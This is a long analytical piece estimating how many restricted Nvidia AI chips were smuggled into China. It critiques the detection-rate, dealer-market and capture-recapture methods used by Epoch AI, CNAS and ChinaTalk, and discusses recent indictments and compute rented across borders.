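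The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. Its entry is the whole gap of about 50,000 chips between its imports and Nvidia's count. US authorities have investigated the company since 2024, and on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive US exports, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that the department cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies were or would become involved in diversion. Such a risk is enough to blacklist a company but falls well short of a finding that chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

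Nvidia may also have miscounted. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang's testimony that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections of shipments, so some of the 50,000 chips may be in places Nvidia could not inspect. The shortfall could also be larger than 50,000. Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants and their partners set up thousands of non-working dummy servers to show inspectors, and an inspector who counts the dummies as real will report too few missing chips.

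The two big entries could include some of the same chips. Epoch AI treats them as separate because Megaspeed and the buyer in the Super Micro case appear to be different companies, and Super Micro says Megaspeed was never its customer. But prosecutors are examining whether entities linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped smuggle Super Micro products, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*.

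Courts have tested very little of the rest. For Hao Global, one of the smaller cases, Epoch AI took the number of chips believed to have reached China (1,776, or 0.6% of the list) from a plea deal.

The list also omits some public allegations. The Straits Times mentions a 2025 report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built a model using thousands of chips dismantled abroad and brought into China, but DeepSeek is not among the 12 entries. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen described eight H100 smuggling networks whose members spoke to journalists in mid-2024, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Only five of the smaller entries list a sum that large, and some of those come from other sources, so a few of the eight networks are probably missing.

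### Cases since April 2026

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company in California. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announces a three-count indictment over more than $300 million of servers. Prosecutors allege that Lui told manufacturers the servers were for Malaysia and Singapore and then had them shipped on to China. They cite one order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). At eight chips per server, that is about $35,000 per chip, so $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. The total in H100e is probably lower because some of the chips were older A100s.

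In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two Super Micro employees, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The headline of Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives eight. Reports also differ on the number of servers, which matters more here. Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, gives 130, while GZERO Media reports that 74 were allegedly smuggled, worth roughly $40 million. An estimate of what reached China should use only the servers that left Taiwan, so the lower number is safer until a court establishes more.

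The Gigabyte rack in Shanghai is the best-documented and smallest of the new cases. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Bloomberg had found the chips' serial numbers in Chinese documents before Gigabyte traced them. The Rakyat Post adds that Gigabyte had shipped the rack as a sample unit. Chinese central bank records show that companies linked to Alice Huang used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment, much of it at the same data centre, to raise finance. Gigabyte won't say whether Megaspeed was a customer. If it was, the rack's chips may already be among the 50,000 missing chips.

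| New case | Status | Approximate size | Does it belong in n for 2024–25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lui | Indicted | Up to 8,500 H100e | Only the 2024 shipments |
| Taiwan | Indicted | 1,500–2,600 H100e | Only servers that left by the end of 2025 |
| Malaysian seizures | Under investigation | 102 servers | No, officers stopped them |
| Gigabyte rack | Traced by serial number | 180 H100e | If it arrived by the end of 2025 and is not already under Megaspeed |

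Lui's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, so about two years passed between the last of them and his arrest. Epoch AI chose its detection rate to describe what had come to light by April 2026, when Lui's chips were still among the undetected transfers. His indictment therefore raises both n and p, leaving N roughly unchanged. Adding a late case like this to n and dividing by the same rate would overstate N. The estimate should change only if such cases come to light unexpectedly quickly or slowly.

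Operators in western China have been building dozens of data centres that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, and US officials now think smugglers have already brought in more than that, Engadget reports, citing Bloomberg. The case list's total of 157,000 chips is consistent with this. But the 115,000 figure measures the data centres' capacity, so it is a poor basis for either a lower or an upper bound on the number of chips smuggled.

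### Dividing the list by the rate

Epoch AI assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%, and that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. Using its median detection rate of 24.5%:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 920,000 H100e

Without Super Micro and Megaspeed, the same sum gives under 100,000.

Epoch AI's own median from the diversion evidence is about 530,000, much lower than 920,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the difference seems to come from discounts on individual cases, which Epoch AI applies in addition to the general 20%. It models the Super Micro diversion as between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, and the Megaspeed diversion as between zero and 50,000 chips. At the midpoints of those ranges, Super Micro falls to about 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed to about 56,000, and the whole list to about 191,000. This lowers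 the result of the calculation from 920,000 to 625,000, which accounts for three quarters of the difference.

The remaining 95,000 is harder to explain. Epoch AI gives the two discounts only as examples, so it may have reduced other cases too, or assumed that the low end of each range was more likely than the high end. The median of a Monte Carlo model can also differ from the result of putting each input's median into the formula. To get 530,000 by simple division, the list would have to shrink to about 162,000.

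The study also gives two ranges for the detection rate, a 90% interval of 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. The model probably used the range in the note. If Epoch AI drew the rate from a lognormal distribution, a common choice for estimates that could be off by a multiple, the median should be the square root of the product of the range's endpoints. For 10% and 60% that is 24.5%, which matches the median in the note. For 10% and 80% it would be 28%.

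| Detection rate | Full list at 80% accuracy | With midpoint discounts for the two largest cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million H100e | 1.53 million H100e |
| 24.5% | 920,000 | 625,000 |
| 33% | 680,000 | 460,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

At a detection rate of 80%, the accuracy and detection figures cancel out, so the estimated total equals the listed total. At 10%, the estimate is about a ninth of the world's AI compute. This seems too high, but the balance of chips produced and traced cannot rule it out because it is below the 3.36 million H100e cap that the balance gives.

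The bottom right figure is lower than the amount already alleged. The diversion evidence alone can't rule out a total that low, since its 5th percentile is 180,000. The lower bound rises only when Epoch AI combines this evidence with its estimate from the Chinese market.

Dividing by a single rate also assumes that every smuggled chip is equally likely to be detected. Large schemes are probably easier to find. Epoch AI cites a broker called William whose $120 million order was so big that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Survey statisticians correct for unequal detection by dividing each case by its own rate and adding up the results. If investigators find half of the compute in schemes as large as Super Micro's and a tenth of the rest, the full list implies about 640,000 H100e instead of 920,000. Those two rates are invented, but the single-rate estimate could plausibly be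 too high for this reason.

Chance adds further uncertainty because only two very large cases have been detected. If every scheme of that size had a 25% chance of being detected, two detections would suggest a total of eight schemes. But if only 2 schemes existed, the chance of detecting both would be about 6%, and if 22 existed, the chance of detecting no more than two would also be about 6%. Any total from 2 to 22 is therefore reasonably compatible with the evidence, even when the detection rate is known exactly.

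### Rates borrowed from tax evasion and fraud

Epoch AI borrowed detection rates of 25% from tax evasion and 33% from corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip diversion involves invoices, loans and bank transfers. Using 33% instead of 25% cuts the estimate by a quarter.

A tax authority can estimate its detection rate by auditing a random sample of returns very thoroughly and comparing the results with what ordinary audits catch. The corporate figure matches an estimate by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, who used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old wrongdoing. If the new auditors find fraud at 9% of former Andersen clients, while ordinary detection exposes fraud at 3% of similar companies, the ordinary detection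 rate is at most 3 ÷ 9, or 33%. It could be lower, because the new auditors may have missed some fraud too.

Nobody has done the equivalent for chips. It would require a full count at data centres chosen without regard to suspicion, such as every site in one province. Without such a count, the borrowed rates are educated guesses, and there are reasons to think they could be too high or too low.

Chip smuggling may be harder to detect than tax evasion, because tax inspectors have legal powers over the people they audit, whereas US officials cannot simply enter the data centres in China where smuggled chips end up. Checks abroad are often weak. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave them to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

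On the other hand, smuggled servers should be easier to detect than hidden bank balances, because they have serial numbers, need a building and a power supply, and usually pass through several middlemen who may talk. Journalists have also investigated this market unusually closely. Epoch AI's wide interval fairly reflects these conflicting considerations and deserves much more weight than its median.

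The units don't quite match either. The corporate figure is the share of fraudulent companies that are caught, but Epoch AI applies its detection rate to the amount of smuggled compute. If large schemes are easier to find, the share of smuggled compute that is detected is higher than the share of smugglers who are caught.

### Modelling violation and detection together

In 1990 the economist Jonathan Feinstein proposed a way to estimate the detection rate from inspection records instead of borrowing it. His method, detection-controlled estimation, starts from the fact that an inspector who reports nothing may have visited an honest site or missed a violation. It therefore uses two equations. One gives the probability V that a site violates the rules, based on traits such as its size and owner. The other gives the probability D that an inspector finds a violation if there is one, based on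 things like the inspector's experience and the length of the visit. The records then have these probabilities:

P(violation found) = V × D

P(nothing found) = 1 − V × D

The analyst chooses the values that make the actual pattern of findings most likely. Feinstein applied the approach to tax returns and to safety inspections of American nuclear plants.

The records show only the product of the violation rate, V, and the detection rate, D. Finding violations at 6% of sites could mean that 6% are in violation and inspectors miss nothing, or that 24% are and inspectors catch a quarter. To separate V from D, the analyst needs something that affects detection but not violation, and the choice of inspector is a good candidate. Suppose an agency assigns inspectors to data centres at random, and inspector A finds missing chips at 6% of sites while inspector B finds them at 3%. Their sites are alike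 on average, so B must be half as good as A at finding violations.

Even this determines only the ratio. If A catches every violation, 6% of sites are in violation, but if A catches half, 12% are. The analyst can estimate the actual violation rate by assuming a particular mathematical form for the two equations, as Feinstein's models do, or by finding one group of inspections thorough enough to count as complete. The second approach is far more convincing. Without either, the method still gives a lower bound of 6%.

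To use the method for chips, analysts would need a record of every inspection, including those that found nothing. They would also need to know each buyer's purchases, ownership and power supply, who inspected each site, and how many chips the inspectors counted. At present they have a list of alleged violations but no list of the buyers who passed inspection. Nvidia and BIS presumably hold parts of the missing records. The monthly supplier reports under the November 2026 rule should help identify the buyers, but they won't show who was checked or how well.

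The basic model also counts every reported violation as real. That is reasonable for a tax auditor who can inspect the accounts, but Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of the alleged chip diversion did not happen. An analyst would need a third equation for false accusations and more data to estimate it.

### What Nvidia's lack of evidence could show

For a long time Nvidia responded to reports of smuggling by saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (the wording in the July 2025 article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*). If a search finds no cases, n is zero, so the formula gives an N of zero whatever the detection rate. That conclusion is too strong when the search may have been poor.

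A better approach is to estimate how many schemes could have escaped detection. If each scheme has an independent chance p of being detected, the chance that all N stay hidden is (1 − p)^N. If p is 25%, ten schemes would all escape about 6% of the time, so a search that finds nothing is fairly good evidence that there are no more than about ten. If the search is worse and p is only 5%, finding nothing is equally good evidence that there are no more than about 58.

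Nvidia's search was probably not very good. The company sells chips to computer makers, which sell servers to cloud companies and data centres, and Huang told senators that the smuggling happened further down the chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". By July 2025 journalists had been interviewing sellers of restricted chips in China for a year. Nvidia's statement was poor evidence that smuggling was rare, though it could be defended as a claim that the company had no proof of its own. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang at the December 2026 hearing of denying the evidence when it was already front-page news.

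Huang had changed his position by then and admitted the smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips and had found no proof against Megaspeed. His admission is good evidence that smuggling occurs, because he had strong reasons to deny it. But it doesn't help estimate the amount, since he gave no number and described no case that Epoch AI could add to its list.

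Nvidia has recently begun requiring customers to use software that tracks chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). If the software reports reliably and most buyers run it, a future statement that Nvidia has found no diversion would be much stronger evidence than the one in 2025, at least for the chips the software tracks.

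## Counting sellers, and combining the estimates

An estimate scaled up from detected cases depends on a detection rate that nobody has measured. Analysts can avoid needing that rate by counting dealers in China, who have to advertise to find customers. Multiplying the number of dealers by what each sells in a year gives the size of the market, including deals that no investigator noticed.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) uses this approach to estimate how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the paper. The paper's median estimate is about 140,000 chips, and Epoch AI gives the 90% interval as 17,000 to 772,000.

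### Dealers and cloud companies

The model is a Monte Carlo simulation of two smuggling routes. On the dealer route, shell companies in third countries buy fairly small batches of chips from resellers, and dealers in China resell them. In July 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips online. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own searches of three Chinese websites. Some of those sellers may have had no chips or run several shops, and other sellers may not advertise, so the model uses a 90% interval of 38 to 150 vendors, from about half to about double the number found.

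Sales per vendor are much less certain, with a range in the model of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The bottom of the range, about 200 chips a year, is the average that Grunewald and Fist calculated from press reports. They extended the range upwards because journalists had described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, though they acknowledge that journalists are more likely to hear about large orders.

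On the cloud route, real cloud companies in South and South-East Asia order chips directly from server makers and send some to China. The model has one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Grunewald and Fist counted about ten suitable companies in each of four countries and assumed that at most a quarter were involved. They capped orders at 100,000 because larger ones tend to get into the news.

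They gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the dealer route on a large scale, and a 20% chance that they used both. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that the framework is wrong, and the model fills it with noise. They favoured dealers because most press reports in 2024 were about dealers.

### Checking the median by hand

As with Epoch AI's detection rate, the median of each input is roughly the square root of the product of its endpoints. For the dealer route:

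√(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5 vendors

√(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565 chips per vendor per year

75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips

The same method gives an estimate of about three cloud companies, each ordering 32,000 chips and diverting 63% of them, for a total of 63,000 diverted chips. If smugglers used both routes, the median total would be about 220,000. If we give that scenario a weight of 20% and assume symmetric noise, the overall median rises from 118,000 to just under 140,000, which is consistent with the published figure.

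The estimate for the dealer route depends heavily on the largest orders. The middle value for sales per vendor, 1,565 chips a year, is nearly eight times the average in the press reports. If every vendor sold only the press average, the dealer route would carry about 15,000 chips. If the top of the range for sales per vendor were 500 chips a month instead of 1,000, the median for the dealer route would fall to about 84,000.

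Grunewald and Fist also counted advertisements. They found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers on one of the sites stated their stock, it averaged 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to every listing gives:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

This is close to the dealer estimate, but it measures stock at one moment in December 2024, not a year's sales. Several sellers may have been offering the same chips, and some listings were probably fake. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

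### Why the upper tail is so long

The table multiplies low, middle and high values for the number of vendors by low, middle and high values for their sales.

| Vendors | 204 chips a year each | 1,565 chips a year each | 12,000 chips a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 8,000 | 59,000 | 460,000 |
| 75 | 15,000 | 118,000 | 900,000 |
| 150 | 31,000 | 235,000 | 1.8 million |

The lowest total is 110,000 chips below the middle one, and the highest is almost 1.7 million above it. The gaps differ this much because the errors are symmetrical as multiples, and multiplying a total adds far more chips than dividing it by the same number removes. The totals in the corners of the table are unlikely because both inputs would have to be extreme at once. If the sales range is a 95% interval, as Epoch AI describes it, the dealer route alone has a 90% interval of about 19,000 to 750,000 chips, nearly the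 same as the published interval for the whole model.

The long tail also pulls the mean well above the median. The mean for the dealer route is about 220,000 chips, and an official who needs an expected total should use that figure rather than the median.

A better count of vendors would barely narrow the estimate. Even if the count were known to be exactly 75, the interval would still run from about 21,000 to 650,000, because most of the uncertainty is about what each vendor sells. Reporters could reduce that uncertainty far more by getting full sales records from ten vendors than by finding another hundred advertisements.

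Such a wide interval supports only cautious conclusions. Grunewald and Fist write in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, and in another that a total above 100,000 is more likely than not. The second wording is right, because the probability in their model is about 60%. Their October 2023 forecast is another reason for caution. They gave a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there was a concerted effort, and their later median estimate was 11 times that number.

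### Epoch AI's version of the market

Epoch AI used the same basic multiplication for the market side of its study but changed how sales vary between vendors. In the CNAS model, each run of the simulation draws one average sales figure and applies it to every vendor, so their sales are all high or all low together. If each vendor gets a separate draw instead, high and low sellers largely cancel out, and the interval for the dealer route narrows to about 95,000 to 420,000.

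Epoch AI considers the range from a single draw unrealistically wide and the range from separate draws unrealistically narrow. Its own model combines a market-wide shock with differences between vendors. All three versions have the same mean, but the median is 118,000 chips with a single draw and about 200,000 with separate draws, because a few very large sellers then appear in almost every run. Epoch AI's choice therefore raises the median without any new evidence about sales.

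The model also covers 2025. Journalists published fewer vendor counts that year, so the model uses a wider range of 20 to 200 vendors. It splits the year into three periods because the United States restricted the H20 from April to July. For those months, it allows each vendor to sell at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year, to account for a reseller called Gate of the Era, which the *Financial Times* reported had moved almost $400 million of chips. The three periods share a source of error, because treating them as independent would make the annual total look too certain.

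Finally, Epoch AI allows for buyers who arrange their own imports. It assumes that 57% to 96% of smuggled chips pass through intermediaries, with a median of 82%, which raises the estimated total by about a fifth. It assumes this partly because every known case of diversion involved intermediaries. As Epoch AI acknowledges, this is weak evidence, because a company that smuggles for itself doesn't need to advertise and is harder for journalists to find.

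The market-side estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Averaging the two sides

Epoch AI combined this estimate with its estimate from detected cases, which has a median of 530,000. In each run, the model draws one total from each estimate and takes a weighted average, giving more weight to the detected cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The published median is 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than that of either estimate, and the median is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though the higher estimate has less weight.

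A small example shows why. Suppose each side is equally likely to give 100, 300 or 900, in thousands of H100e. The median on each side is 300. Two independent draws can combine in nine equally likely ways, with these averages:

100, 200, 200, 300, 500, 500, 600, 600, 900

The mean is still 433, but the median is now 500, because one high draw pulls an average up more than one low draw pulls it down. The chances of a total as low as 100 or as high as 900 have each dropped from one in three to one in nine, because both draws have to be that extreme.

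Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging has both effects. Its report doesn't give the weights, but a 60% weight on detected cases, with independent draws, nearly reproduces the published result. The table keeps that weight and changes only how the sides are combined. The first two rows are Epoch AI's figures, and the others are approximations calculated from them.

| Method | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
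|---|---|---|
| Detected cases alone | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Market alone | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Average of independent draws | 660,000 | 290,000–1.5 million |
| Average of draws with a correlation of one half | 630,000 | 230,000–1.7 million |
| Average of draws that rise and fall together | 600,000 | 200,000–1.9 million |
| One side picked at random in each run | 590,000 | 190,000–1.9 million |

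Averaging independent draws from two estimates makes sense when both measure the same thing and their errors are unrelated, but the two estimates here share some evidence. Five press cases appear in both, and the orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips that widened the range of vendor sales also seem to be among the detected cases. Epoch AI notes that some chips in the *Financial Times* report on the market may be the ones prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case.

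This overlap matters little because the five shared cases make up only about 3% of the compute on the list of detected cases. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for most of the rest, and neither was used to estimate how much a typical dealer sells. Both estimates also assume the same mix of chips, which is a more serious weakness. If smugglers carried fewer Blackwell chips than Epoch AI believes, both estimates are too high.

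The errors are therefore probably correlated, but far from perfectly. If the correlation is 0.5, the chance that the true total is below 290,000 rises from 5% to about 10%. Epoch AI's median holds up fairly well under any of these methods, but Epoch AI is too confident in saying that the total is "almost certain" to exceed the 300,000 already alleged.

### Counting what two lists share

Capture–recapture is a method for inferring a total from the overlap between two lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. A week later they catch 50 fish, and 10 have marks. Marked fish are a fifth of the second catch, so they are probably about a fifth of the lake, which must hold about 500. In general:

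N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, and m is the number of animals in both. The method is useful for smuggling because we can estimate the detection rate from the overlap between two lists of cases instead of guessing it. If one list contains a quarter of the cases on an independent second list, it presumably contains about a quarter of all cases.

Epoch AI's study has two tables that look suitable, though it does not use them this way. One lists 12 cases of diversion. The other has six entries with chip counts for sales inside China, leaving out Gate of the Era because its sales are part of a larger entry. Five cases appear in both tables, so:

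N = 12 × 6 ÷ 5 = 14.4

The two tables contain 13 different cases between them, so this would mean that only one or two have escaped notice, a detection rate of about 90%. Epoch AI's median for that rate is about 25%.

The estimate is unusable because the two lists are not independent. In each of the five shared cases, the same reporting described both how someone obtained the chips and how they were sold in China, and Epoch AI entered the case in both tables. This double entry makes the overlap large however many cases there are in total. If the lists had shared only one case, the same formula would have given 72.

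The formula also requires every case to be equally easy to find, but a $2.5 billion scheme leaves far more traces than a student with six chips. The sixth entry in the market table is a newspaper's total for many deals over several months, not a single case. Even with a correct count of cases, we could infer little about compute, since the next unseen case could be as small as the student's or as large as Super Micro's.

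A useful calculation would need lists from sources that don't rely on each other. C4ADS's searches of procurement contracts and shipping records, for example, did not depend on what journalists had found. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier C4ADS investigation found $6.48 million of chips in several years of government records. But those contracts name the final buyer, while an indictment usually names the exporter, so an analyst could miss that both describe the same chips. Missed matches reduce m and make the estimated total too high.

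With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them. Bernard Silverman used this approach in 2014 to estimate that the United Kingdom had 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery, from fewer than 3,000 known cases. The approach requires many cases that appear on some lists but not others, and public records of chip smuggling contain far too few.

### Three estimates side by side

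ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a third estimate, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria. He took the CNAS median for 2024, counted each chip as one H100e, and ran his own Monte Carlo model for 2025. His median is 312,000 H100e for 2025 and 452,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined.

The table puts the published medians together, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
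|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), as converted by Epoch AI | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e, both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

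The estimates are closer when counted in chips than in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. It puts the Hopper share in the CNAS estimate at about 67%, with weaker A100s making up the rest. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk does. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which chips dealers sold, and a good sample of seized or photographed hardware could settle that part.

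ChinaTalk's total also depends on how Zakaria combined the years. He added the two annual medians to get the median for the total, and added the ends of the annual intervals to get the ends of the total interval (17,500 + 176,000 and 780,000 + 565,000). This assumes that if 2024 was a very high year, 2025 was too. If the errors in the two years were independent, the same inputs would give a median of about 490,000 and a low end of about 260,000. The correct method would bring his estimate closer to Epoch AI's.

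His result for 2025 was also sensitive to a single news story. Before prosecutors announced the Super Micro case, the median was 240,000 H100e. After the announcement, he raised the lower limit on smuggling, which increased the median by 30%. He published both figures, which helps readers see how far the next large case could move the estimate.

The three estimates overlap substantially, but the overlap isn't independent confirmation, because Zakaria used the CNAS figure directly and Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for vendors and their sales. If dealers sell only 200 chips a year each, all three medians are probably too high.

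ChinaTalk estimated the total compute available to China in two independent ways. Zakaria added smuggled chips to lawful imports, Chinese-made chips and compute rented abroad, and got 2.8 million H100e. His colleague Nick Corvino estimated what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same number. This match is weak evidence of how much was smuggled, because the 90% interval for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggled compute could be zero or twice Zakaria's median without moving the total outside that interval.

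Grunewald and Fist instead estimate what share of the AI compute that China acquired in 2024 was smuggled. Their median estimate is 10% for training models and 6% for running them. The difference comes largely from the H20, which China could still import that year. They assume that an H20 runs models at 80% of its theoretical speed, against 12% for an H100. On that assumption, the two chips run models at about the same speed, even though the H20's theoretical speed is only about 15% of the H100's. A count in H100e leaves out this difference in efficiency, so it overstates how much smuggled chips added to China's ability to run models.

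### A report of 240,000 chips

In November 2026 The Information reported that a network of companies linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. Most were H100s and H200s, with some A100s. Reuters could not independently verify the allegations, according to Outlook India. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from the Ministry of Home Affairs, confirms that the police and customs have been investigating Megaspeed and other companies since February 2025 over possible false declarations, but it does not confirm the number of chips.

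The implied price is plausible, since $7.5 billion divided by 240,000 is about $31,000 per chip, in line with other known sales. But Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* describes the $7.5 billion as the value of everything the network acquired, including $4.6 billion of imports through Megaspeed. Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites outside China. If those are among the 240,000, no more than about 154,000 went to China, unless Nvidia's count was wrong or the chips moved later. Outlook India reports that the network also rented out compute from data centres in South-East Asia, so some chips may have served Chinese customers without entering China.

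Companies linked to Alice Huang listed equipment in the Chinese central bank's credit registry to raise finance, but the registry covers only a small part of the network's hardware. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China* reports up to 764 AI servers and modules in these listings. At eight chips each, that is about 6,100 chips, or 2.5% of 240,000. The registry leaves out equipment that nobody used as security, so the small number is not evidence against the 240,000 figure. The filings can't confirm that figure either, because they don't show whether the servers contained banned chips or when they entered China.

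If The Information is right, the largest error in the CNAS model was the low weight on cloud companies. Spread over 2023 to 2025, 240,000 chips would be 80,000 a year, almost seven times the most a dealer can normally sell in the model. Even 154,000 chips would be far too many for a dealer. But 80,000 a year is easily within the model's range for one company on the cloud route, which had only a 20% chance of being in use.

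The report would change Epoch AI's estimate less than its chip count suggests. It would raise the Megaspeed entry from 50,000 chips to as many as 240,000, but Epoch AI counted most of the missing chips as Blackwells, at 2.5 H100e each. The entry's compute would therefore rise from 111,000 H100e to between about 150,000 and 240,000. Blackwell chips did reach the same Shanghai site, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A second company described a Blackwell server there in loan documents in late 2025. If one network brought in 240,000 H100e, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval would look unlikely, since it would leave only 50,000 for all other smugglers, but the median would still be plausible.

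### Data centres in western China

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported on the western data centres planned for 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. US officials then believed that only about 25,000 such chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). That is less than a fifth of the CNAS median for 2024 alone, but within its 90% interval. People familiar with US investigations doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000 chips. By November 2026, officials believed the trade was worth billions of dollars, according to The Straits Times. At about $30,000 a chip, even $2 billion would buy about 67,000 chips.

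The plans covered 39 projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai. By June 2025, at least seven had started construction or won contracts to supply computing services. About 70% of the planned capacity was at a single site. The project documents did not reveal where the chips would come from, according to The Decoder's summary of the same *Bloomberg* investigation. One developer planned to start with 250 servers, or about 2,000 chips, which is a more realistic guide to what it expected to obtain soon.

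Reuters searched more broadly in November 2026, reviewing more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures from across China. Reuters' *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* puts the projects' combined value at more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion), including buildings, power systems and projects that are only planned. Baptista's *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* lists individual projects, including one in Inner Mongolia worth 1.5 billion yuan that would have 625 H200 servers, or about 5,000 chips. At that cost per chip, 23 billion yuan would cover roughly 77,000 chips.

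That figure is far below Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, but the two are hard to compare. The search missed private purchases and any project whose documents don't mention Nvidia. It also included older chips that China could import lawfully, such as H800s, and chips that may never arrive. One centre in Gansu planned to install about 3,072 H100s and H200s, but the tender documents do not show whether any had been delivered.

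## Compute that is used across a border but never shipped

The estimates so far count chips that entered China. A Chinese developer can also rent chips that stay abroad. For example, a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor buys Nvidia servers, and a customer in Shenzhen uploads code and data over the internet, runs the job and downloads the result. Malaysian customs records the servers when they arrive. After that only data crosses a border, so customs has nothing more to record, however many foreign customers use the chips.

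Cloud companies keep detailed records of this use, because they have to log which account used which chips, and for how long, to bill their customers. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served companies based in China, and none of them would say. King (2026) writes in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that, as far as she knows, providers don't share the figure with the US government either.

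Even a complete log could mislead, because if a reseller in Singapore rents the chips and passes on access to them, the log lists the reseller rather than the final user. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, according to National Law Review. Those records should help an investigator find out who is behind a reseller, but they don't provide a national total.

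### Chips and chip-hours

For rented compute, the quantity to estimate is the number of chip-hours that foreign customers use, not the number of chips that anyone owns. One chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Weighting by speed gives H100e-hours:

H100e-hours = chips × H100e per chip × hours rented × share of that time in use

Suppose a Chinese company rents 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Johor for 90 days and keeps them busy 80% of the time. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the company uses:

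2,000 × 2.5 × (90 × 24) × 0.8 = 8.64 million H100e-hours

Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, this is equivalent to about 990 H100e running all year. An analyst who counted the chips would have reported 5,000 H100e, about five times as much. If four Chinese companies rented the same servers one after another, adding up the chips in each contract would give 20,000 H100e from a stock of 5,000.

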